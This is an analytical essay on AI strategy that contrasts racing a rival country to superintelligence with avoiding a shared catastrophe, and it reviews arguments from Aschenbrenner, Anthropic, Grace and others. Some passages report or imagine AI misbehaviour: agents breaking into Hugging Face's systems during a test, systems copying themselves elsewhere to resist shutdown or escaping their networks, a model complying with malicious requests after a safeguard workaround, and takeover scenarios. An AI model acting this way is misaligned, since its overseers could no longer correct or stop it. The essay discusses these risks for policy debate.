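# Winning the AI race or escaping a shared danger: two ideas of victory in AI strategy

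## Two meanings of winning

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) talk about winning in two senses. For many politicians and company executives, it means building the most capable systems before a rival country does. The United States and China lead the field, so each usually casts the other as that rival. For many AI safety researchers, winning means getting through the arrival of such systems without a catastrophe, so people everywhere win or lose together. Donald Trump has expressed the national version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and fear a contest that the AI wins and every country loses.

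The difference affects how people judge the same decision. Suppose a laboratory finds, late in training, that it cannot explain some of a model's behaviour, and delays the release by six months to investigate. Someone who measures success against a foreign competitor sees the delay as lost time, while someone who worries about the model sees it as worthwhile, even though the two may agree on every fact about the model.

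### Victory over someone who resists

The older meaning of winning comes from war, where the victor brings about an end state that an opponent has fought to prevent. In *Theory of Victory*, Bartholomees (2008) recounts the three elements of victory described by Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist: the enemy loses more material strength, loses more morale, and admits both by giving up his intentions. The admission matters most here, because only an opponent with intentions can give them up. A contributor to a publication of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) likewise distinguishes war from natural threats and economic competition because the danger in war comes from an enemy determined to counter what we do.

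Rivals, unlike earthquakes, can study their opponents, as Russian and Chinese planners studied the American way of war. Brad Roberts describes this in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, a study of deterrence written before the 2020 US election. Both governments were alarmed by how quickly the United States and its partners defeated Iraq's army. Short of money in the 1990s, they invested in military thinkers, and in 1993 each turned its strategy toward regional wars against a high-tech opponent. Roberts concedes that outsiders cannot be certain what lessons the planners drew, but one available lesson was that American forces must cross great distances and fight from bases, ports and airfields that an enemy can attack.

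Even against an opponent, victory is less clear-cut than the score of a match. Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, treats it as a political assessment on which people can legitimately differ. In the 1973 war with Israel, Egyptian forces crossed the Suez Canal and held their ground for a time, but by the end the Israelis had isolated one of the two attacking armies and could have destroyed it. President Anwar Sadat still persuaded Egyptians that they had won, and Bartholomees thinks this claim allowed him to accept the Camp David accord. So one side can win without the other losing. Sometimes neither side wins, and a victory that breaks the victor's economy, army or society is useless.

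Nuclear weapons made the destruction of war outweigh any plausible gain from winning. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) reasoned that an attacker who must fear retaliation would suffer more destruction, even as the victor, than any defeated nation in history, so no victory would be worth it. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there is a good chance, is enough. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces, which until then had been to win wars, must now be to avert them.

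Under deterrence, success means that no attack comes. Brodie thought superiority in bombs would matter relatively little, because the power that had more would suffer incalculable destruction anyway. Deterrence still depends on an opponent who weighs the threat and holds back, and Brodie meant his programme to influence that opponent's decision. Where the ruler was a madman, he hoped at least to influence the generals.

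Not every strategist accepted this, and some of the dissenters were early users of the phrase "theory of victory", meaning an account of what success would look like and how one's actions would bring it about. Colin Gray argued for such a theory in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979), where he warned that if deterrence failed, a president could only surrender or proceed without a clear strategy. The Nixon administration had settled for sufficiency instead of victory, as the blog Arms Control Wonk recounts in *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*, and the school that held victory possible revived when Ronald Reagan took office. By 2008 Bartholomees was using the phrase for war in general and complaining that the profession still lacked a theory of victory. Writers on AI later borrowed heavily from nuclear strategy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works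 that draw lessons from it and found that authors use its concepts even where they think the two technologies differ a good deal. Convergence Analysis, a research group, took "theory of victory" from warfare and defined it for AI as an endgame combined with a plausible strategy for reaching it. Its endgame is a state in which the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future stays negligible, at least for long enough that people can plan carefully, and it involves no defeated opponent. The group argues that even nuclear deterrence falls short of this standard, because it works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally.

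### What could go wrong

Most of the argument concerns AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI that does AI research could build a better successor, which would do the research faster still. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues say its early stages have arguably begun, because AI agents now write much of the code for AI engineering. They also report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas must still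 go through procurement and production.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Developers train many systems by rewarding them for results, and a capable system may earn the reward in a way nobody wanted. Rendall and colleagues cite reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were supposed to be taking a test. A misaligned AI could do harm without malice. Rendall and colleagues borrow an example from Stephen Hawking, in which an engineer floods an anthill to build a dam but bears the ants no ill will.

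Misalignment need not be a disaster if the operators notice it and switch the system off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For example, an operator might order a shutdown and find that the system has already copied itself to computers elsewhere. How likely this is remains contested. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such surveys measure opinion, and Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in the same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

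A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Convergence Analysis gives the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 as an example, or at least the threat of one. But the United States never turned the monopoly into control over Soviet weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The usual worry about AI is that a superintelligent system could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence, and so prevent the retaliation on which Brodie relied. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly.

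States can end up racing even when none of them is aggressive. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond, and all end up less safe. Roberts gives the example of missile defence. The United States built a limited defence of its homeland against states such as North Korea, knowing that Russia and China might see a need to adjust their own forces to keep their nuclear deterrents credible. With AI, a government might speed up its programme only because it fears falling behind, and its rival, unable to see the motive, might do the same.

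With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate three dangers that the phrase "AI race" tends to run together.

A rival could use AI to invent new weapons, disable a country's deterrent, or gain a decisive strategic advantage and dictate terms. Such a rival is an enemy in the ordinary sense, with intentions and the ability to adapt, so defeating or deterring it makes sense as a goal. But much of what people call the AI race doesn't involve this danger. Hatz reports that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. A country that sells more AI services than another has outdone a competitor, which by the test in the NIDS publication is different from defeating an enemy.

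The AI race may itself start a war, and Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Military automation leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. AI capability can't be counted the way missiles can, so both sides may believe they would win. A state that sees a rival close to a decisive advantage may strike first. Fighting could also start over Taiwan, whose status is disputed and where much of the world's supply of advanced chips originates. All this is inferred from earlier crises, and Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt: policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed state over computer research that looks harmless. Both sides are equally frightened and neither need want a war, but trying harder to beat the other makes one more likely.

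People may lose control of AI, which no government intends and none would gain from. Convergence Analysis contrasts this with the nuclear case, in which a state that builds a bomb need not worry that the bomb will escape its control and end civilisation. The builder of a misaligned superintelligence may be among its first victims, and the builder's rivals would not benefit. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect states to have an interest in sharing solutions, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A superintelligence that resisted shutdown could fairly be described as an enemy, but that enemy does not exist while people are still deciding how, or whether, to build it, and the danger at that stage comes from what the engineers do not know.

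### The two frames side by side

Evidence and framing both affect which of these dangers a speaker emphasizes. A frame is a way of describing a problem that picks out a cause, a culprit and a remedy, and leaves others out. In the standard account, which the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993, a person framing an issue can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though not every frame does all four. A frame in this sense can be accurate.

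The rivalry frame describes AI strategy as a contest that one country or bloc must win against another. People who use it worry that the rival may develop advanced AI first, and they believe it would abuse the power. They blame the rival's ambition and often also rules that slow their own companies. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a remedy in the form of a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

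In the shared-risk frame, the aim of AI strategy is to avoid a catastrophe that would harm all sides, whoever caused it. People who hold this view see the central problem as the fact that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, and they blame haste and immature safety methods. They consider it reckless for any country to gamble with everyone's future, and they want countries to slow down, share safety research and agree on limits. In 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which are also dangers that cross borders.

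| | Rivalry frame | Shared-risk frame |
|---|---|---|
| What success is | One's own side reaches the most powerful AI first and keeps the advantage | The world avoids catastrophe, and people can still correct or stop their AI systems |
| Who can lose | The side that comes second | Everyone, including the side that built the system |
| What a lead is worth | Security and influence, and at the extreme a decisive strategic advantage | Time for safety work, if the leader uses it so; nothing if the leader loses control |
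| What time pressure means | Each month of delay helps the rival | Each month of haste leaves less time for safety work |
| What counts as progress | More capable models, more computing power, a wider gap | Better methods of testing and control, and agreements that rivals can verify |

Most positions combine the two ideas of winning. Rendall and colleagues argue against racing, but they count being overtaken by a rival among their three dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely, in part because a healthy lead could give it time to make AI safe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want the United States to compete with China while each country deters the other from a bid for dominance. The Palme Commission told the Cold War's adversaries in 1982 that they could be safe only together, but it did not expect them to stop being adversaries.

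The two ideas of victory were already mixed in early debates about the atomic bomb. Shortly after Hiroshima, as Convergence Analysis recounts, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority with the sole power to make atomic weapons, so that wars would end for everyone. To get there, he proposed that the United States use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament almost everywhere else. If that took one or two wars, he expected them to be brief and to end in American victory. Albert Einstein also wanted world government, but he thought that even the best available victory in such a war would leave Western Europe in ruins and the victors policing the Soviet Union for generations.

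## The case for beating a rival to advanced AI

One position in AI strategy closely resembles Russell's plan, in which one country would use a temporary lead to bring about a safer order for everyone. Its supporters want the United States and its allies to reach the most powerful AI first, many of them partly because the technology frightens them. They reason that advanced AI will give great military and economic power to whoever has it, and that a large enough lead may never close. A dictatorship with such a lead could do terrible and perhaps irreversible harm, whereas a democracy could use part of its lead to work on making AI safe and then bargain with its rivals from strength.

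Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the argument most fully in June 2024, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a more cautious version in *2028* (2026), which describes a good and a bad scenario for 2028.

### Why second place might be disastrous

A country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be different because it could invent everything else. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in under ten years. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a smaller gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft,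 and the ground war lasted only a hundred hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He believes a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because tiny drones could sabotage its missiles and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

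Nobody has seen any of this happen, and Aschenbrenner concedes that we don't know the limits of science or what might slow it down. There is some evidence for a more modest claim, that building advanced AI first can give a country a serious advantage, though one far short of world domination. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which is describing its own product, Mythos Preview. The model can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. With access to it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Had a Chinese laboratory built such a model first, its government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the weaknesses.

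Leads in most technologies shrink as rivals copy the leader, but a lead in AI might widen. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better training methods, which let it get more out of every chip. Aschenbrenner thinks that in an intelligence explosion, a country with a lead of a few months could have AI far beyond human level while its rival's was still at human level.

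People who fear an authoritarian winner point out that rulers have always needed people to enforce their orders, and that people can refuse. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines that obey, and could have AI search every citizen's life for signs of disloyalty. No earlier dictatorship was permanent, but this one might be. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both have the Chinese Communist Party in mind, and Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. He also does not claim that Western values are the right ones. He values democracy because it lets people discover and correct their mistakes, which they could no longer do under a regime that nobody could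 remove.

A democratic winner would have the same powers. Aschenbrenner expects that anyone who held them would find it hard not to use them, and he puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks existing law isn't fully equipped to restrain their use. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that a drone army could carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. According to the news site The Decoder, in an essay that January he supported AI for national defence but set absolute limits against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. The argument therefore depends on the winner remaining a democracy, but it gives less reason to expect this than to fear a rival's victory.

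### Spending the lead

This case differs from plain nationalism in claiming that a lead makes everyone safer. Aschenbrenner expects the worst danger to come in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when engineers might have to stop for six months to check a system, or move much of their compute from making AI more capable to studying how to control it. He calls this cashing in parts of the lead. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind. Aschenbrenner predicts that a country with so small a lead would not pause, and that even if it won, the victory would probably be pyrrhic.

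Aschenbrenner considers a treaty in which the rivals agree to slow down together fanciful. He contrasts it with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each. A side that secretly built more would have gained little, because the other could still retaliate. If a few months' lead in AI brought dominance, each government would have a strong reason to cheat and would know that its rival did too. He thinks a government alarmed enough about AI to want a treaty would also fear losing enough to break it.

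People who hold this view consider unilateral restraint even worse. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if companies in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement on them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, restraint would be less risky than Amodei supposes.

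Aschenbrenner wants an eventual deal with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would guarantee not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He expects them to agree because they would have no better option.

### What the proponents have asked for

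The first official version of the case was less dramatic. It came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In its 2021 *Final Report*, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The executive summary covers drones, hacking, disinformation and economic strength, but not superintelligence. In their covering letter, Schmidt and the vice chair called the country unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era.

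The commissioners wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted to keep American chips at least two generations ahead of China's, attract more foreign talent, and give the vice president a council to run technology strategy. Some of this would have suited the companies of two commissioners, Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, and Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, since both companies sell computing to the government. But NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same report, recommends separating supply chains with China only in key sectors and holding a regular high-level dialogue between the two governments. The commissioners also listed principles for continued cooperation with competitors as one of two prerequisites for winning.

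By 2024 the goal had grown from leadership in a family of technologies to AGI. Aschenbrenner wanted AI laboratories to guard their secrets far more closely, build their largest data centres in the United States, and work with the military and intelligence agencies. In October of that year Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits, in which he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, deny chips and chipmaking equipment to its adversaries, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with any country that joined, until even its opponents found it better to stop competing and accept the same terms.

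In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, regardless of one's ethical preferences. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. A writer in the magazine *Current Affairs* said Amodei's later essay depicted a shockingly simplistic world of good democracies and bad autocracies.

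A month after *Machines of Loving Grace*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It wanted leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to get long-term contracts and the highest priority in defence procurement.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Officials proposed to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and power supply, and export American chips and models together. The plan also covered research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but most of it concerned building faster. That December the administration started Pax Silica, a coalition on chips and AI supply chains. According to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI*, Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom joined. The membership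 overlaps with the entente that Amodei had in mind, but CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, noted that Canada and the European Union, both targets of Washington's anger, were absent.

Company heads and officials repeated the theme in 2026. In its May paper Anthropic, which competes with the firms it wants to restrict, asked the government to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad. In August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote him alongside Trump, who said in September that the country was ahead of China and would stay there.

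### A race without a finish line

Astronauts either reach the Moon or they don't. The NSCAI commissioners warned in 2021 that the race for AI supremacy was unlike the space race, and four years later the administration's Action Plan drew exactly that comparison. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a point after which one side has conclusively won. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts: the quality of the models, how widely each country uses them at home, whose systems the rest of the world runs on, and whether each society stays stable while its economy changes. China could have slightly weaker models and still come out ahead if it adopted them faster and sold them cheaply. (The company still ends its paper with the hope that democracies will be "winning in 2028".)

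Aschenbrenner believes in something like a finish line, a moment when one country's lead becomes permanent. His plan depends on it, because he would offer China a deal only once American victory was clear. If the contest continues without such a moment, the United States will always have a reason to postpone the offer. The months before such a moment would be extremely dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects countries to be strongly tempted to destroy an enemy's data centres before its lead becomes irreversible, and he presents the deal partly as a way to prevent such an attack.

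The Gulf War is also an odd model of final victory. The coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in four days, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Afghanistan too, but it withdrew after twenty years and the Taliban returned. Proponents can answer that the stronger side chose not to use all its strength in these limited wars, and that a contest for control of the future would be different. That is a reasonable answer about fighting, but it doesn't explain how a country would turn military superiority into a settled world order, which it would have to do for the result to be "permanent".

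A more modest version of the case does not depend on anyone winning outright. The NSCAI commissioners believed that AI gives significant advantages to first movers, and Anthropic wants democracies to be ahead while governments settle the rules for the technology. But coming second is also less harmful in this version, because a country that loses a continuing contest can recover, whereas a country under a permanent foreign dictatorship could not. The modest version therefore justifies taking much less risk with safety than Aschenbrenner's does.

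### How long a lead lasts

At the time of writing, Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could infiltrate them with almost no effort. A spy might steal the research ideas behind a model, some of which he says a person could explain in an hour's phone call, or the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A country that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion without having to train one. If it took fewer precautions, it might overtake the country it had stolen from.

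Developers can copy much of a laboratory's work without breaking in, by training their own model on the answers of the laboratory's stronger one. This is called distillation, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Chinese companies also get access to restricted chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, since American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Anthropic estimates the American lead at several months or more and hopes that tighter rules could extend it to between one and two years.

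The United States has not consistently tried to protect its lead in AI. CEPA reports that it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, while pressing its partners to coordinate their export controls. Pablo Chavez, whom CEPA quotes, says Washington expects discipline from the coalition but makes exceptions for itself. This weakens any plan that relies on governments to put keeping the lead ahead of revenue.

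The proponents' best reply is that a thief can copy a model but not the data centres that run it. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic disagree about how much chips will hold China back. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could overcome its disadvantage in chips, since a Huawei chip cost perhaps two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip of equal performance and China could build power stations much faster than the United States. Two years later Anthropic cited an analysis forecasting that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that forecast is right, an advantage in compute should outlast an advantage in ideas. But it is still unclear how much compute a country needs to do serious damage, and a laboratory needs far less to copy the leader's results than to discover them. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian Institute for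 International Affairs (oiip), predicts that the future of the race will depend on this contest between companies that protect their best systems and rivals that replicate them more cheaply.

Theft also weakens the argument for racing in a way that its supporters seldom discuss. If copying erodes every lead, it would erode a Chinese lead too, which makes both the permanent dictatorship and the long American breathing space less likely. A proponent could say that only the American lead would erode, because the Chinese state guards its secrets better than American companies do. That may be true, but locking down American laboratories in response would make it harder for China to tell whether they were working on safety or on weapons, which would worsen the security dilemma.

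### Do leaders slow down?

The promise to use the lead for safety work is hard to keep because a country may be a year ahead of its rival while three of its companies, which decide when to release their models, are only weeks apart. Anthropic fears that Chinese laboratories close behind would push American firms to skip safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. That is plausible, but American competitors put the same pressure on each other, and a wider lead over China doesn't reduce that pressure. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, a few American laboratories share the frontier, the American lead is still growing, and democracies use the time to set rules. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone giving up part of the lead to work on safety, and none of the three policies it recommends there would require this.

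The most famous precedent is discouraging. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one, so the project's leaders had, in effect, a very large lead. They kept going at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the original reason for the work had gone, and hardly anyone followed him. The United States was still at war with Japan, which may explain much of this, but the leader in a race can usually find a similar reason not to slow down.

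The Action Plan came out when American companies were ahead, and officials sought to extend that lead by cutting rules. According to a report that Rendall and colleagues cite, Trump said in September 2026 that reining in AI required only a smart president. Amodei, however, saw the administration's executive order on AI as a small step toward a greater role for government.

Proponents can answer that a lead makes caution possible but that a law is needed to require it. In his June essay Amodei asked for rules modelled on those for aviation. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of training compute for risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Such a law would bind every American company, so none would lose ground at home by being careful. It would also make companies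 use the lead over China for caution, as Aschenbrenner wanted. By September Amodei was calling for the whole industry to pace itself, which suggests that he no longer expected the lead alone to produce caution.

Anthropic also argues that it matters who leads because laboratories differ in how careful they are. By its count, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a common trick for getting round safeguards led one DeepSeek model to comply with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. These figures are a reason to prefer an American lead if the worry is criminals and terrorists. They are weak evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, since a model can refuse every malicious request and still pursue goals that its makers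 never intended. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, favours the free world winning the race to AGI but accepts that existential risks remain for any winner.

Aschenbrenner models his bargain from strength on nuclear weapons, where the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to build bombs. He calls this the only path that has been shown to work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty roughly followed that pattern, but the United States drafted it with the Soviet Union, a rival that could destroy it, and five countries already had the bomb when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the loser would have no such protection and would have to trust the winner's promise not to interfere. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him telling an interviewer that the survival of the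 Chinese Communist Party is at stake, which is unlikely to make its leaders trust the offer. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make promises they cannot break, which would make the plan considerably better. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in their reply that the assumptions that make winning look so valuable also make the race too dangerous to run.

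## The case that all sides win or lose together

Many safety researchers think that nobody yet knows how to direct a superintelligence, while supporters of a race assume that whoever builds one will be able to. If the researchers are right, building one first would not be a victory, because a system that escaped its American operators would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped its Chinese operators.

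In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that developers find it easier and easier to build systems that know what people want, but harder to build systems that care. A system with almost any goal may also try to break out of its computer network to pursue it with less interference. Brundage sees reason to hope for solutions but thinks that comprehensive ones are still unknown. In the Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, explains that the damage would cross borders because a system trying to preserve itself could copy itself onto badly secured computers all over the world. Brundage thinks human oversight of AI is one of the areas where the United States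 and China could probably find common ground.

The argument is conditional on engineers failing to control such systems, and it doesn't show that they will fail. It leaves open what would happen if they succeeded, which is the question critics focus on most.

### Thin ice

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. A nuclear war involves an enemy and a pandemic does not, so the comparison doesn't settle which kind of danger AI is. Signing the statement also did not commit anyone to slowing down. Amodei signed it, and seventeen months later he proposed his entente of democracies.

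Later that year Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues asked AI researchers about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they report that 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than those other problems.

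The day after the statement came out, Grace published *AI Is Not an Arms Race* in Time. In a classic arms race, two countries spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but neither dares to stop because the other would then win. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She imagined a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and that he would sprint more carefully than Bob. Anthropic's claim that it matters who leads, because some laboratories are more careful than others, is open to the same objection if even a careful laboratory cannot race safely.

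Companies and governments plainly are racing, so many people find it hard to accept that all sides win or lose together. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, calls that a fair response but points out that people can race when it is not in their interest. She pictures cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates for fear that their enemies will get one first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so seeing a neighbour pull one in is a poor reason to pull in a bigger one. Whether racing is in anyone's interest matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and not trying to negotiate. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already described the neglected alternative. Someone who fears that others will build a machine that seizes the world can try to stop anyone from building it, rather than try to build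 a safer one first.

An analogy can't show how likely each outcome is, though. If some of the horses do hold treasure, a city that refuses them all may fall to a luckier neighbour. Grace's *Time* essay lists what the choice of whether to race depends on, including how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the case for racing using its own assumptions. Its proponents assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but they conclude that if both were true, a country that raced would be in danger from its rivals, from its own AI, and from whoever controlled that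 AI.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. It might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited. The United States could avoid this if China did not grasp what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to work in secret, but China could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to allow the spare months for safety work that Aschenbrenner considers essential. Protecting the research from spies would stop the rival from keeping pace through theft, but would also give it more reason to use force.

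Katzke and Futerman support this with a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly launched attacks. That is weak evidence, since players in a war game risk nothing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would attack over research, but think an attack would be most likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

The danger from the AI itself also follows from the racers' assumptions. A system that could defeat every other army could defeat its owner's as well. Its advantage would have to arrive suddenly to be decisive, because rivals would see a gradual one coming and either copy it or interfere. But sudden progress gives engineers less time to adapt their methods of control, which may stop working as systems become more capable. So anyone who believes in the decisive advantage should also raise their estimate of the risk of losing control. Katzke and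 Futerman take no position on how high that risk is, and even a short time might be enough if control turns out to be easy.

Even if the country avoids war and keeps control of its AI, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over the country's own citizens as over foreigners, and could stage a coup. Aschenbrenner relies on the American constitutional tradition to prevent this. Katzke and Futerman reply that people racing to superintelligence would have to build it quickly, in secret and without public input, and so outside that tradition. They suggest that the result might, at best, be enlightened despotism.

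The trap applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a long contest for influence, as Anthropic does, can avoid it, and Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. They also think governments caught in the trap could cooperate, because each would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Neither government would gain by cheating, so even imperfect inspections might be enough to sustain cooperation. But this follows only if both governments mainly want to survive. One that wanted to dominate the other might think a secret lead was worth the risk.

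### What a crash programme could not fix

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues from national self-interest. It describes several ways AI could kill at least a hundred million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned system could take over, or someone could use an obedient one to dominate everyone else. Countries could fight a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could weaken societies until they collapsed. People could hand over one task after another to AI, because their competitors were doing so, until nobody was in charge. Alignment research deals directly only with the misaligned takeover, so a country could win the race, solve alignment and still have a catastrophe years later.

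Proponents of racing reply that safety research itself needs advanced AI, both to study and to use as an automated researcher. If so, slowing down would hold back safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that faster development shortens the time available at every stage. If a race doubles the pace, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. This assumes that everything else stays equal. A racing government could in principle hire many more safety researchers, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw people and computing power into making AI more capable.

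Racing also makes safety tests less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it knows how to handle its most capable system. Good tests can show the developer that it is about to pass that point, but this helps little if pressure from the race keeps it from stopping.

Holding back alone may not be enough. A study in 2020 found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people running several of them dismissed safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the study, fear that the least cautious developer will decide the outcome for everyone. But the same logic can work in the world's favour, because a country that learned to control advanced AI and published its method would probably find other countries eager to adopt it. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are Rendall's co-authors, so the two papers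 are not independent verdicts.)

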